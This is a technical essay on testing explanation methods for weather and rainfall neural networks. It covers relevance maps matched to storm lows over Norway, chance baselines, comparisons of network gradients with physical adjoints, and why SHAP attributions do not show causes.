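A small convolutional network estimates the probability of heavy rain on a given day and on each of the next six days. It uses three ERA5 maps for the first day: the west-east wind at 850 hPa, the south-north wind at the same level and the sea-level pressure. The maps cover much of the Northern Hemisphere with 128 by 128 cells, each 117 km wide. Every value is a departure from the cell's average over the training years. Heavy rain means a regional average of more than 23.2 mm in a day, which is the 95th percentile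 in ERA5. The researchers trained the network on 1979–2008, tuned it on 2009–2016 and tested it on 2017–2024.

They measured skill by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of heavy-rain forecasts that come true, and recall is the share of heavy-rain days that the network forecasts. A perfect model scores 1, and a constant forecast scores 0.05, the frequency of the event. The network scored 0.60 for the same day, 0.15 three days ahead and 0.11 six days ahead. The same-day task is easier than forecasting because the network's input includes that day's winds and pressure. Persistence scored slightly above 0.1 at one day and about 0.06 after that. The network beat both references at every lead time, but not by much beyond three days.

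### Matching relevance to lows

ERA5 contains 840 heavy-rain days for the region between 1979 and 2024. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues computed a relevance map for each day at seven lead times, 5,880 in total, and scaled each map so that its positive values summed to 100%. They then identified patches, connected areas where every cell holds more than 0.1% of the relevance (an even spread would give each cell 0.006%), and discarded any that held less than 10% in total.

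The positions of the lows come from an existing catalogue, which has about 17 lows a day on this map. A patch matches a low if any of its cells lies within 500 km of the low's centre. If a patch matches several lows, the procedure first tries to split it, and then picks the low whose 500 km circle overlaps most with the patch. A forecast with several matching patches is assigned to the low matched by its strongest patch. The catalogue is independent of the network but not of its inputs, because the tracking algorithm finds lows in the same ERA5 pressure field that the network uses.

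On the day of the rain, 93% of the predictions matched a low. The share fell to 72% two days before and 54% three days before, and then stayed at about a third. The matched lows were also much deeper than usual, with a median central pressure of 969 hPa against 997 hPa for all lows in the catalogue. Most same-day matches were just off the Norwegian coast. One and two days earlier, most were further west in the Atlantic, as one would expect of storms that travel east. Almost none were in Asia, the Pacific or the tropics.

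The pattern of relevance within the storms was also plausible. In averages centred on the matched lows, pressure relevance peaked at the centre, and wind relevance peaked about 500 km out, mostly ahead of the storm and to the right of its path, where the winds are often strongest.

### How many matches chance would give

The preprint gives no chance level for the match rate, but a rough estimate is 6% for a single cell in a random place. The map covers about 224 million square kilometres, and 17 circles of 500 km radius cover 13.4 million of them. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a polar map enlarges the low latitudes.

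Large patches match more often, because one cell near a low is enough. For a round patch of radius *r*, the low can be anywhere within 500 + *r* km of the patch's centre. If lows are scattered at random over the map area *A*, the probability of at least one match is

*p = 1 − exp[ −17π (500 + r)² / A ]*

This gives 21% for a patch with a radius of 500 km and 31% for one of 750 km. Patches of this size are quite likely, because a patch whose cells are barely above the 0.1% cutoff needs about 100 cells to reach 10% of the relevance, and 100 cells make a circle with a radius of 660 km. The chance is higher in the Atlantic storm track, where lows are more common. With twice the average density of lows, it is 38% for the smaller patch and 52% for the larger.

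*A convolutional network learns about the North Atlantic storm track* (Guillaume-Castel, Sobolowski and Li, 2026), an earlier conference abstract on this work, reported that one to three patches dominate in more than 90% of cases. A second patch raises the chance of at least one match, which is 38% for two patches of 500 km radius even at the average density.

The scaling that Bommer and colleagues use for attribution methods, with 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one, also works for the Norwegian match rates, as (match rate − chance) / (1 − chance):

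| Days before the rain | Predictions matched to a low | Score if chance is 21% | Score if chance is 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 37% | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 30% | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 34% | 0.16 | −0.06 |

Random placement cannot explain the matches up to two days ahead, but it could explain nearly all of them from four days on. The locations of the matched lows at these longer lead times also suggest chance matches. Roughly 10% of predictions matched a low already in the European sector, and about as many matched one in the eastern Atlantic. Lows usually travel east, so most of those over Europe would have moved on or died out before the rain arrived.

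Guillaume-Castel and colleagues traced the same-day lows back in time and found that, at longer leads, more predictions matched a low than there were same-day lows already formed. Some matches must therefore belong to other storms, which they suggest may be related to the one that brought the rain. In the public review of *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones* (2026), an anonymous referee asked whether the matches might be coincidence. Given the chance level, coincidence seems the simpler explanation at leads of four days or more.

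### Does the network follow individual storms?

Random placement is too weak a baseline for the short lead times, because there is nearly always a low close by when heavy rain falls in Western Norway. A network that gave high relevance to the Norwegian Sea regardless of the weather would score well on the same-day test. The westward shift at longer leads does not rule this out, because the network has a separate output for each day and could have learned a fixed region for each. Such a network would have learned where the storm track lies, which is real physics, but it would not be tracking individual storms.

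A shuffled comparison would show whether the match comes from the network's fixed geography or from its response to each storm's position. The relevance map for one heavy-rain day would be compared with the lows of another heavy-rain day in the same season, and this would be repeated many times to see how far the match rate falls. If it fell from 93% to 85%, fixed geography would account for most of the result, whereas a fall to 40% would mean the network was responding to where each storm was.

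The depth of the matched lows has a similar problem, because the comparison group contains every low on the map in every season, including shallow ones over Asia and the subtropics. The referee suggested comparing only lows near Norway. The attribution method also favours deep lows, since relevance tends to grow with an input's departure from average. An untrained copy of the network might therefore highlight the deepest lows too, but the study did not test this.

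The choice of LRP rule also affects which patches appear. In the convolutional layers, the researchers passed back only positive contributions. This gives smooth, coherent patches, but a ridge of high pressure that made rain less likely could leave little trace. The final layers do keep negative relevance, but the matching counts only positive patches. Integrated gradients gave similar patterns with much more noise, so switching to that method might well lower the match rate even with the same network.

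This combination of rules is a good choice because it is nearly the same as the one that came closest to the truth in Mamalakis and colleagues' test with circular and square frames. However, Bommer and colleagues found that a combined rule of this kind gave more robust but less faithful maps on their convolutional network.

The sample also favours the network. If heavy-rain days are spread evenly over the years, about 550 of the 840 come from the training period and fewer than 150 from the test period. The preprint's example storm, on 14 August 2005, is from the training years. The network gave it a probability of 84 to 88% at leads of three to six days, with most of the relevance along the track of one low. The probability is so high partly because training gave heavy-rain days 19 times the weight of other days. Correcting for this weighting lowers it to roughly 22 to 28%. That is still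 over four times the usual frequency, at leads where the network has little skill on new data, so the network may have partly memorised the event.

All 840 cases are days on which heavy rain fell, whatever the network had predicted. Because every map sums to 100%, a forecast of 3% counts as much as one of 90%. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues argue that a relevant low can raise the probability without lifting it over the warning threshold. That is a fair reason to include missed events but not to leave out dry days, which are needed as a comparison for the 93%. The referee asked for separate results for hits, misses, false alarms and correct forecasts of no heavy rain.

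Other work on weather networks has used the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used it to compare internal features of the AI weather model GraphCast with catalogued weather systems. Some features matched tropical cyclones or atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of strong vapour transport. For atmospheric blocking, where a stationary high diverts the usual flow, the best F1 score was only 0.1, so the test could give a negative result.

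Even a perfect match in position would not show that the forecast depends on the low. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues claim only statistical alignment, not a causal link. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) tested for dependence in Aurora, a large AI weather model, using the Great Storm that hit Europe in 1987. Masking the 1% of input cells with the highest LRP relevance in the North Atlantic sector changed the pressure forecast for Europe 3.31 times as much as masking a random 1%.

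That control is easy to beat because the random cells are scattered across the whole Atlantic, and many are too far from Europe to affect the forecast much. Masking an area of the same size and shape around a different low would be a harder test. In the Norwegian case, one could replace the matched low with average conditions and see whether the predicted probability of heavy rain drops more than it does after replacing another Atlantic low of similar depth.

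### The same check with SHAP and moisture

The three input maps contain 49,152 numbers, far too many for KernelSHAP. Kasteleyn and Lucic chose LRP for Aurora because SHAP scales poorly to such grids. DeepSHAP can handle the size, but its single-cell values are noisy, so the researcher would need to sum them over blocks before looking for patches. For convolutional networks, Bommer and colleagues recommend PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that groups correlated inputs.

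A neater solution is to make the storms the players. With six lows in the Atlantic and European sectors and the rest of the map as a seventh player, the exact calculation takes 12,800 model runs with 100 background days. Each low then gets its own SHAP value, and no 500 km rule is needed. Pressure and wind around a low should be replaced together, because each largely determines the other. The cut-out area also needs a gradual edge, because a sharp one would add a false front to the network's input. Using background days from the same season with an Atlantic low but no heavy rain in Norway would show what distinguishes the storms that bring heavy rain there.

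Moisture is the largest gap in the original design. In *Characterization of the atmospheric environment during extreme precipitation events*, Michel, Sorteberg and colleagues linked 78.5% of daily precipitation extremes in southwestern Norway in 1979–2018 to atmospheric rivers, compared with 59% further north along the coast. The Norwegian network had no direct moisture input, so the study doesn't show whether such a network learns the role of humidity. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues mention total column vapour and vapour transport as suitable inputs for work on atmospheric rivers.

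If vapour transport is added, its attributions should lie along the moist band that reaches the coast, which usually runs on the warm side of the low, some distance from the centre. Wind attributions should favour onshore winds. A network that responded only to deep pressure minima would pass the original test but fail this stricter one. To show that it had learned more than "moist air means rain", a network would also have to give low probabilities when an equally moist band missed Norway.

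Mamalakis and colleagues came close to this with a network that used 850 hPa winds and total column vapour to count atmospheric rivers in simulated weather maps. It correctly classified 62% of test cases as having none, one, or two or more. For one map with two rivers, DeepSHAP and the combined LRP rule placed the wind attributions mostly on the winds of those rivers, while integrated gradients gave only noise. They did not measure the overlap, which a test would need to do over many maps, with and without rivers.

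The matching could also consider direction. Essafouri, Seznec and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Explainable AI in Weather Forecasting*, summarise gradient maps for a chosen region and variable, such as rain around Paris, as ellipses with a centre and a main axis. Fitting such ellipses to SHAP maps would show whether the attributions for vapour transport run along the moist band or across it.

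Researchers would also have to set the failure criterion in advance. Bommer and colleagues expected their climate networks to rely on a cooling patch in the North Atlantic, but every attribution method scored poorly on that region. They took this as a possible sign that they had chosen the region badly. That may be right, but a test cannot count against a network if researchers change the expected region after seeing the results. For Norway, a usable criterion would be that the rate of matches with atmospheric rivers on test-period hits must exceed the rate from shuffled dates by at least 20 percentage points.

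The record is long enough for that at short lead times. With 150 test events, the 95% margin is about 4 points on a match rate of 93% and about 8 points on a rate of 35%. Splitting the events into hits and misses would widen both margins, so the test period alone is probably too short to distinguish a weak physical signal from chance at leads of four days or more.

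## Comparing attributions with the governing equations

The Norwegian test compared attributions with the positions of storms. A stricter comparison is possible where a physical model of the same system exists, because its equations determine how much a forecast should change when an input changes. A researcher can compute that response and check the network against it.

### The tangent-linear model and its adjoint

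A physical forecast model turns an initial state *x*₀ into a later state *x*ₜ. Its tangent-linear model is the matrix *M* of first derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in the initial state:

*δx*ₜ *= M δx*₀

Each entry of *M* is a sensitivity, such as the change in tomorrow's rain in Bergen for one extra gram of vapour per kilogram of air over the Azores today. One run of the tangent-linear model gives the effect of one initial change on every output, so finding which of a million initial values control the rain in Bergen would take a million runs. The adjoint, which is the transpose of *M*, runs from the forecast back to the initial state and gives the effect of every initial value on one output in a single run. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* (Errico, 1997) describes sensitivity analysis as the principal use of adjoints, from which all the others derive.

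The gradient of a neural network is the same kind of quantity as an adjoint sensitivity, because backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs, just as an adjoint does. Vonich and Hakim (2024) explain in *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* that the adjoint of a physical model needs its own code, which takes a lot of tedious work to write. Its developers must also decide how to treat processes that switch on and off, such as rain. For a network, standard software computes the gradient automatically.

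An adjoint is an imperfect reference because its sensitivities may differ from the response of its parent model. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), which describes adjoint software for the ocean and atmosphere, lists three possible reasons: the response is nonlinear, the adjoint is inexact, or the adjoint contains an outright error. SHAP values also need a different reference from gradients, because they measure contributions relative to a baseline rather than local rates of change.

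### Three references for a chaotic system

Higgs and colleagues dealt with both problems in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* by choosing a system simple enough for exact derivatives. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published it in 1963 as a drastic simplification of convection in a fluid heated from below, and it is now known as Lorenz-63:

*dx/dt = σ(y − x)*

*dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y*

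*dz/dt = xy − βz*

Here *x* measures how fast the fluid overturns, *y* the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *z* how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With the usual constants (σ = 10, ρ = 28, β = 8/3), the state circles within one of two lobes, arranged like a butterfly's wings, and switches irregularly between them. Small changes in the state have little effect inside a lobe, but near the middle they determine which lobe the state enters next.

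The equations give the sign and size of every sensitivity. For example, the effect of *x* on the rate of change of *y* is *ρ − z*, which is +8 when *z* is 20 and −7 when *z* is 35. A forecast 0.25 time units ahead takes 25 steps, and its tangent-linear model is the product of the derivative matrices of those steps.

Higgs and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers to make this forecast from the current *x*, *y* and *z*, using 64% of a 200,000-step simulation for training. The network had an R² of 0.9999 on unseen data. They then explained its forecasts with seven methods: the gradient, input-times-gradient, three rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), integrated gradients and SHAP. The SHAP values were exact because three inputs have only eight subsets. SHAP and integrated gradients both used the mean state as the baseline.

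Each family of methods had its own reference, computed by applying the method's formula to the derivatives of the Lorenz equations instead of the network's.

| Reference | How it is computed | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-linear model | The derivatives themselves | Gradient |
| State-weighted | Each derivative times the value of the input | Input-times-gradient, LRP |
| Path-integrated | The average derivative on a straight line from the baseline, times the change in the input | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

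These calculations do not use the network, so its errors cannot affect the references. The first reference is an established tool, but Higgs and colleagues devised the other two for this test.

### Agreement in sign and in magnitude

At each state, an explanation consists of nine numbers, one for every pairing of an input with an output. Higgs and colleagues compared the explanations with the references at 500 states, using four measures:

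- Sign agreement is the share of numbers with the same sign as the reference. It leaves out the weakest quarter of the reference values, whose signs are mostly numerical noise.
- Dominant-variable accuracy is the share of cases in which both pick the same most influential input. Guessing would be right one time in three.
- Rank correlation shows whether both put the three inputs in the same order.
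- Magnitude correlation shows whether the sizes, ignoring sign, are large and small in the same places.

The methods fell into three groups, and each group was closest to the reference built for it. SHAP and integrated gradients formed one group, and input-times-gradient and LRP formed another. The LRP rule that passes back only positive contributions, which the Norwegian study used in its convolutional layers, fit its group least well. Its correlation with input-times-gradient was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the other two LRP rules.

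Sign agreement was 0.90 to 1.00 against the matching reference and still 0.65 to 0.76 against a wrong one. Magnitude correlation separated the two cases much better. It was 0.86 to 0.99 for the matching reference (excluding the positive-only LRP rule) and 0.19 to 0.33 for a wrong one.

Matching signs are therefore weak evidence. Random signs would match half the time, and Higgs and colleagues point out that the Lorenz equations fix the sign of each derivative, which all three references share. Weighting by the input changes some signs, but since *x* and *y* are negative about half the time and *z* never is, a gradient and a state-weighted attribution should still have the same sign in about two thirds of cases, however different their sizes.

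A rain model can pass a sign test just as easily. More moisture, ascent and convergence all raise rainfall, so a network gets these signs right even if it has learned only that moist, unsettled days are wetter, or if it gives humidity a tenth of its true effect. A test of magnitude would catch the underestimate of humidity, but it needs a reference for the size of the effect, and the textbook expectations in most published rain studies give only the direction.

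A researcher could get a closer reference for SHAP than the path-integrated one by running the Lorenz equations on the same eight combinations of real and baseline values and computing the SHAP values of the physical system. The two references would be identical for the instantaneous rates of change, because the only non-linear terms in the equations, *xz* and *xy*, are products of two variables, which both methods split equally. Over 25 steps, differences between the references build up. The earlier flood study computed SHAP values directly from its stormwater simulator in this way. This approach requires no derivatives, so it works with any physical model that can run forwards from altered inputs.

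### Accurate forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

Despite its R² of 0.9999, the network had not learned the dynamics equally well everywhere. At each state, Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the true system stretches small changes, using the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretching in the tangent-linear model. High ratios are typical of the unstable corridor between the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the mismatch with the matching reference fell as this ratio rose (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80). Forecast error rose only weakly with the ratio (correlation 0.23). The explanations from these six methods thus tended to be closer to the physics in states where the forecasts tended to be worse.

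They explain that errors grow quickly in the corridor, so a network must have roughly the right sensitivities to forecast well there. Errors hardly grow inside a lobe, and many wrong sets of sensitivities lead to nearly the same forecast. Low forecast error inside a lobe is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the dynamics.

Part of the pattern may come from the measure of mismatch, which was one minus the cosine similarity between the explanation and the reference. If the network's derivatives had errors of the same size everywhere, unrelated in pattern to the true derivatives, the cosine similarity would be 0.98 where the true derivatives are five times as large as the errors and 0.71 where they are the same size. The network would then look better in the corridor because the true derivatives are larger there.

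Either explanation gives reason to distrust attributions for easy forecasts. During a long dry spell under a subtropical high, a network can correctly predict no rain with almost any small weights on wind and temperature, so training on those days does little to correct the weights. If the attributions are scaled to 100%, as in the Norwegian study, the arbitrary pattern from such a day would look as strong as the pattern from a storm.

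Higgs and colleagues also question whether attribution methods should be scored on robustness to small changes in the input. Near a tipping point, a small change in the weather can produce a large change in the outcome, so an explanation that shifts abruptly there may be correct.

### From three variables to a convecting fluid

Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case. Three numbers fully determine the system's future, and the training data contain no noise. A precipitation network, by contrast, has many overlapping inputs that only partly determine the rain. The Lorenz network also takes the state at only one time as input, so the results do not cover how attributions are distributed over past time steps in an LSTM or a transformer.

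Rain also has thresholds, which the Lorenz equations lack. Suppose no rain falls below a relative humidity of 80%, and 0.5 mm falls for every percentage point above it. At 78%, the derivative is zero, and so are the tangent-linear and state-weighted references. But relative to a baseline of 90%, the correct SHAP value for humidity is −5 mm, because the forecast drops from 5 mm to zero. A reference built from local derivatives would wrongly count that value as an error.

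In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) simulated two-dimensional convection, the problem that Lorenz had reduced to three variables. They trained four networks of different designs on the same simulations to forecast the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead. As a reference, they used the adjoint of the same simulation, so the networks and the physics described the same system.

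| Network, from most to least accurate forecasts | Mean cosine similarity with the adjoint | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | about 0.3 | about 2 |

All four networks forecast the flow well, with relative errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. However, three of them had average relative sensitivity errors above 1, meaning their gradients were on average further from the adjoint than a map of zeros would be. The adjoint showed a continuous band of sensitivity upstream, along the side of a warm or cold current that later enters the region. In the Swin Transformer's gradients, this band broke up into patches of mixed sign.

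Chen, Zhan and colleagues also perturbed the initial states and reran everything. Each network's gradient correctly predicted that network's own response to small changes, so the gradients were faithful to the networks and the errors came from what the networks had learned. A deletion test would not have detected these errors.

The model with the best forecasts also had the best sensitivities, but forecast skill did not correctly rank the sensitivities of the other three. A simple physical check did reveal a problem with the Swin Transformer. It forecast the full flow better than AFNO, but its error in the total heat carried by the fluid grew until it exceeded AFNO's. For a rain network, a comparable check would be whether the forecast rain is consistent with the water supplied by moisture convergence and evaporation.

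### Weather models against physical adjoints

For the atmosphere, the published comparisons use gradients rather than SHAP values or other attributions. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) studied Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in February 2010. They used SFNO, an AI weather model trained on ERA5, to compute the gradient of the 36-hour forecast of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. They compared this gradient with sensitivities from the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model that includes cloud processes and convection.

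The maps were very similar. In both models, the moisture sensitivity was greatest along a narrow filament inside an atmospheric river west of Portugal, with negative values on either side, so a sharper moisture contrast would have strengthened the storm. The wind sensitivities had the same S-shaped pattern in both models. When Baño-Medina and colleagues added a perturbation based on the network's gradients to the initial state, the kinetic energy rose by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting the perturbation lowered it by about as much. Moving the perturbation 20° west had almost no effect, which shows that its location mattered to the forecast.

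However, SFNO's maximum sensitivities were generally lower than the other model's, and it depended so strongly on geopotential that this partly masked the effects of the other variables. The researchers knew of no physical explanation for a positive sensitivity high in the atmosphere. They call the comparison "purely qualitative" because the two models differ in initial data, resolution and variables.

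The choice of humidity variable affects the temperature maps, just as it affects the expected sign of temperature. If the humidity input is held fixed, warming the air adds vapour in SFNO, which uses relative humidity, but not in COAMPS, which uses specific humidity. The two temperature sensitivities therefore measure slightly different effects, so the similarity between the temperature maps is harder to interpret than the similarity between the wind maps.

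Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, judged GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, much less favourably. Data assimilation, which corrects a forecast model's initial state with new observations, relies on adjoints, and they tested whether a network's gradient could replace one. To check that GraphCast's gradient was computed correctly, they compared two calculations that should give the same number, and these agreed to 15 digits. They then compared the gradient with the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physical model, for the temperature six hours ahead at one point in a jet stream.

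In MPAS-A, the temperature depended on conditions upstream, in a wave pattern typical of the jet stream. GraphCast's temperature sensitivity was zero everywhere except at the point itself. Its wind sensitivities had a similar upstream pattern but more noise, and its moisture sensitivities were about ten times as strong as those of MPAS-A, mostly above the 250 hPa level. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for the large-scale flow with learned representations of clouds and convection, had realistic upstream patterns but noise at several levels.

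The isolated temperature signal probably comes from GraphCast's design. The network predicts the change over six hours and adds it to the current state, so it starts from persistence, in which each point depends only on its own current value. Training should remove that dependence where the wind carries the air away, but Tian and colleagues' result suggests that it did so only partly. Computing the same attributions for an untrained copy would show how much of the signal comes from the architecture.

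The tenfold moisture sensitivity is harder to judge. The MPAS-A adjoint covers only the motion that the model's grid resolves. It omits condensation and the heat it releases, so some of GraphCast's extra sensitivity could be a real effect. This explanation is less likely above 250 hPa, where the air holds very little vapour. A change of one gram per kilogram there is far larger than normal variations, so even a tiny spurious weight in the network produces a large sensitivity per gram.

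The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in almost every respect. One explained an average over an area after 36 hours, which smooths out noise, and the other explained a single point after six hours. Only one of the adjoints included moist processes. Chen, Zhan and colleagues raise the general objection to both studies that when the network and the reference represent different systems, a discrepancy may come from that difference and not from the gradients. The same objection applies to agreement, which might be closer or looser against a properly matched reference.

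The evidence closest to rainfall comes from a workshop talk, *Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity* (Doyle and Lloveras, 2026). Doyle and Lloveras report correlations above 0.7 between sensitivities from machine-learning models and from physical adjoints in more than 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. They also show side by side how the precipitation forecast for the California floods of February 2019 depended on vapour at 700 hPa in GraphCast and in the COAMPS adjoint. A correlation of 0.7 means that the two maps share about half their variance. This is good evidence that such models have learned something about where rain-bearing moisture comes from, but not that the size of each sensitivity is right, because the correlation would be the same if GraphCast's moisture sensitivities were all ten times too large.

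### Why skilful networks may respond wrongly

Training may push a weather network towards the wrong response. In slides for a workshop at ECMWF, Penny argues that networks trained to minimise squared error learn the average of the possible outcomes. The small disturbances that grow quickly in the real atmosphere mostly cancel in that average, so the network's gradients suppress them. This would fit SFNO's low peaks. The argument does not apply to the Lorenz network, because its three inputs fully determined the outcome, leaving nothing to average. That may be why its sensitivities could come closest to the physics in the unstable corridor, where disturbances grow fastest.

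Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that no AI weather model they tested reproduced the rapid growth of tiny perturbations in a physically consistent way. The perturbations should grow faster at first, but in one group of models they did not, and in the other they did only because of numerical noise. These tests measure the response to very small changes, so they are more relevant to gradients than to SHAP values, which are computed by replacing whole inputs with values from another day.

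Small changes in the input can also shift the pattern in a gradient map. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* reports a test on rain around Paris in which added noise changed the forecast by only about 1% but displaced the gradient pattern. A cell-by-cell comparison would then give a low score to a network whose moisture filament has the right shape but lies slightly too far north. Averaging many noisy maps, a common remedy for noise, blurs the filament. A fairer comparison would allow for a small displacement, up to a distance the researcher fixes in advance.

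### References for rain and for SHAP

These comparisons could be extended to SHAP using either a path-integrated or a direct reference. The path-integrated reference needs adjoint runs at several states between the baseline and the storm, and some of these states may be meteorologically impossible. The direct reference, which runs the physical model on mixed inputs, is more practical if there are few players. With moisture, temperature, wind and pressure as four players and one baseline day, it needs 16 runs of a regional weather model. However, winds from one day and pressure from another are out of balance, so the physical model would produce spurious waves. Treating wind and pressure as one player avoids most of this problem and cuts the number of runs to eight.

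Better references for rain may also become available. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026) describes an automatically differentiable version of the widely used regional model WRF, including its cloud, radiation and other physical schemes. Its gradients through 100 time steps are still approximate, partly because the radiation scheme uses discrete look-up tables, but they could supply moist sensitivities that the MPAS-A adjoint lacks.

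Where no adjoint exists, Chen, Zhan and colleagues suggest three indirect checks: whether the gradient patterns recur across events, predict the network's own response to larger changes, and match known precursors. They applied these checks to a network that forecasts El Niño. A network with the wrong physics can pass the first two, as the Swin Transformer did with the second. The strength of the third depends on how specific the known precursors are.

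A more demanding alternative is to test the network against one physical law. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) propose a score for this in *LAWFUL*. The researcher scales a physical input by several factors *α* and measures by what factor the output responds, in the network (*m*_f) and according to the law (*m*_g). The score is

*score = 1 − Σ (m*_f *− m*_g*)² / Σ (m*_g *− mean of m*_g*)²*

where both sums run over the factors *α*. A score of 1 means that the network follows the law exactly. They demonstrated it on a network that predicts the radar signal of a walking person, using the law that the Doppler frequency shift is proportional to speed. Nobody appears to have applied it to weather, but the calculation carries over.

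For rain, the law could be *R = E · w · q*, in which rainfall is proportional to humidity if ascent and efficiency stay fixed. Suppose a researcher multiplies humidity by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the network's rainfall changes by factors of 0.95, 1.0 and 1.05. The score is 1 − 0.005/0.02, or 0.75. A network that does not respond to humidity scores 0, and one whose response has the right size but the wrong sign scores −3. Unlike most rankings, the score can therefore count against a network, and it penalises responses of the wrong size as well as the wrong sign.

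The test also has to stay within the law's limits. In the radar example, the sensor could not resolve speeds above 2.6 metres per second, which capped the scaling factor at about 1.16. For humidity, saturation sets the cap, so air at a relative humidity of 80% allows a factor of at most 1.25. The proportionality is also only approximate, because extra vapour releases heat when it condenses and can strengthen the ascent. A network that has learned this feedback would respond more than proportionally, and the test would penalise it for a correct response. The researcher needs to choose cases in which the feedback is weak, such as steady rain on a windward slope, or take the expected response from a physical model that includes it.

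## Why an attribution is not evidence of a cause

Few rain studies have an adjoint or a simulator to compare their networks with. Most go directly from a SHAP ranking to a claim such as "ascent drives rainfall in this region". This could mean that the network uses ascent to make its forecasts, that ascent helps to predict rain, or that a change in ascent would change the rain. SHAP values are evidence only that the network uses ascent. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues kept to this limit in their Norway study, claiming statistical alignment with storms but no causal link.

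### A toy case with cloud cover

Suppose ascent, *A*, has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and causes 3*A* mm of rain, counted from the average. It also causes cloud cover, *K*, which equals *A* plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. Cloud cover itself has no effect on rain. A researcher without measurements of ascent trains a linear model on cloud cover alone. The best coefficient is the covariance of cloud cover and rain divided by the variance of cloud cover:

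*3 / (1 + 0.25) = 2.4*

Raising the cloud cover without changing the ascent would not change the rain. Yet with average cloud cover as the baseline, the SHAP value of cloud cover at *K* = 1 is 2.4 mm, which is correct because the model does add 2.4 mm to its forecast. The model also explains 80% of the variance in rain, and retraining it on another long record gives nearly the same coefficient. Deleting *K* removes the whole signal, and the positive sign matches the common experience that cloudy days are wetter.

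| Claim about cloud cover | How to test it | Result in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses it | SHAP | 2.4 mm at *K* = 1 |
| It helps to predict rain | Retrain without it | Explained variance falls from 80% to 0% |
| Changing it would change rain | Change it in the physical system | No change |

The difference does not harm forecasts as long as cloud cover and ascent keep their usual relation. But if air pollution raised *K* by 0.5 every day without affecting the ascent, the model would forecast 1.2 mm too much rain each day.

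### How the wrong input gets the credit

Adding ascent to the inputs fully solves this problem only if the ascent data are exact. The best model is then 3*A*, and the marginal SHAP value of cloud cover is zero. But ascent in a reanalysis is uncertain, because few instruments observe it directly and the strongest updraughts are smaller than a grid cell. If the ascent data have an error variance of 0.25, the same as the noise in cloud cover, the best model gives each input a coefficient of 1.33. If the error variance is 1, ascent gets 0.5 and cloud cover gets 2. An input can therefore outrank the true cause of the rain because the data on it are better. This may also affect published rankings of moisture against lift, since observations constrain humidity better than vertical motion.

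Other inputs are affected by rain that has already fallen. If a storm at 3 pm cools a station by 8°C for the rest of the day, the daily mean temperature drops by 3°C. A network that estimates the day's rain from that mean will learn that cool days are wet, and its SHAP values will show low temperature raising the estimate. A reader could easily take this as evidence that cool air brings rain, although the rain cooled the air.

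A study can measure how much its model's skill depends on such timing. In Yi and Seo (2026), *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, a model had to distinguish moments when ice formed on South Korean roads from other moments, and was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding weather fields for the surrounding area raised the score by 0.021 to 0.023 when the fields were from the same moment, and by 0.011 to 0.014 when they were from three hours earlier. Reversed cause and effect may not explain the difference, because older fields are also less relevant. A rain study could retrain its network on inputs that end before the rain begins and check which of its rankings stay the same.

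Location and past rain often serve as proxies for the atmospheric circulation. In the South American LSTM of Domingos and colleagues, both ranked among the most important inputs. Latitude does not cause rain, but a network can use it to learn where the tropical rain belt usually lies. If the belt moved, a network that relied on latitude would still predict rain in the old place. Ismaili and colleagues left sea surface temperature and the share of land out of their inputs partly to stop their network from using geography in this way. They kept surface pressure, which is lower over high ground and could still reveal some locations.

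SHAP can also miss a real cause. A warm sea moistens the air above it, and moist air brings rain. If a network uses only the humidity, SHAP attributes the rain entirely to humidity and the marginal SHAP value of sea surface temperature is zero, although a warmer sea would bring more rain.

Finally, an input can get an attribution because it corrects another input. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrate raise blood glucose, and the patient has eaten breakfast before the test. By their formula, a glucose reading of 130 means about a 21% chance of diabetes after 60 grams of carbohydrate and near certainty after 10 grams. The Shapley value of carbohydrate is therefore negative for large breakfasts, as if eating carbohydrate protected against diabetes.

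Attributions for satellite rain estimates can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a sensor's signal is the sum of two unrelated parts, one from rain and one from the ground below. The best network subtracts the ground's part, so a strong ground signal gets a negative attribution. That attribution reflects only a correction to the sensor's reading, though a meteorologist might explain it by dry soil or heat.

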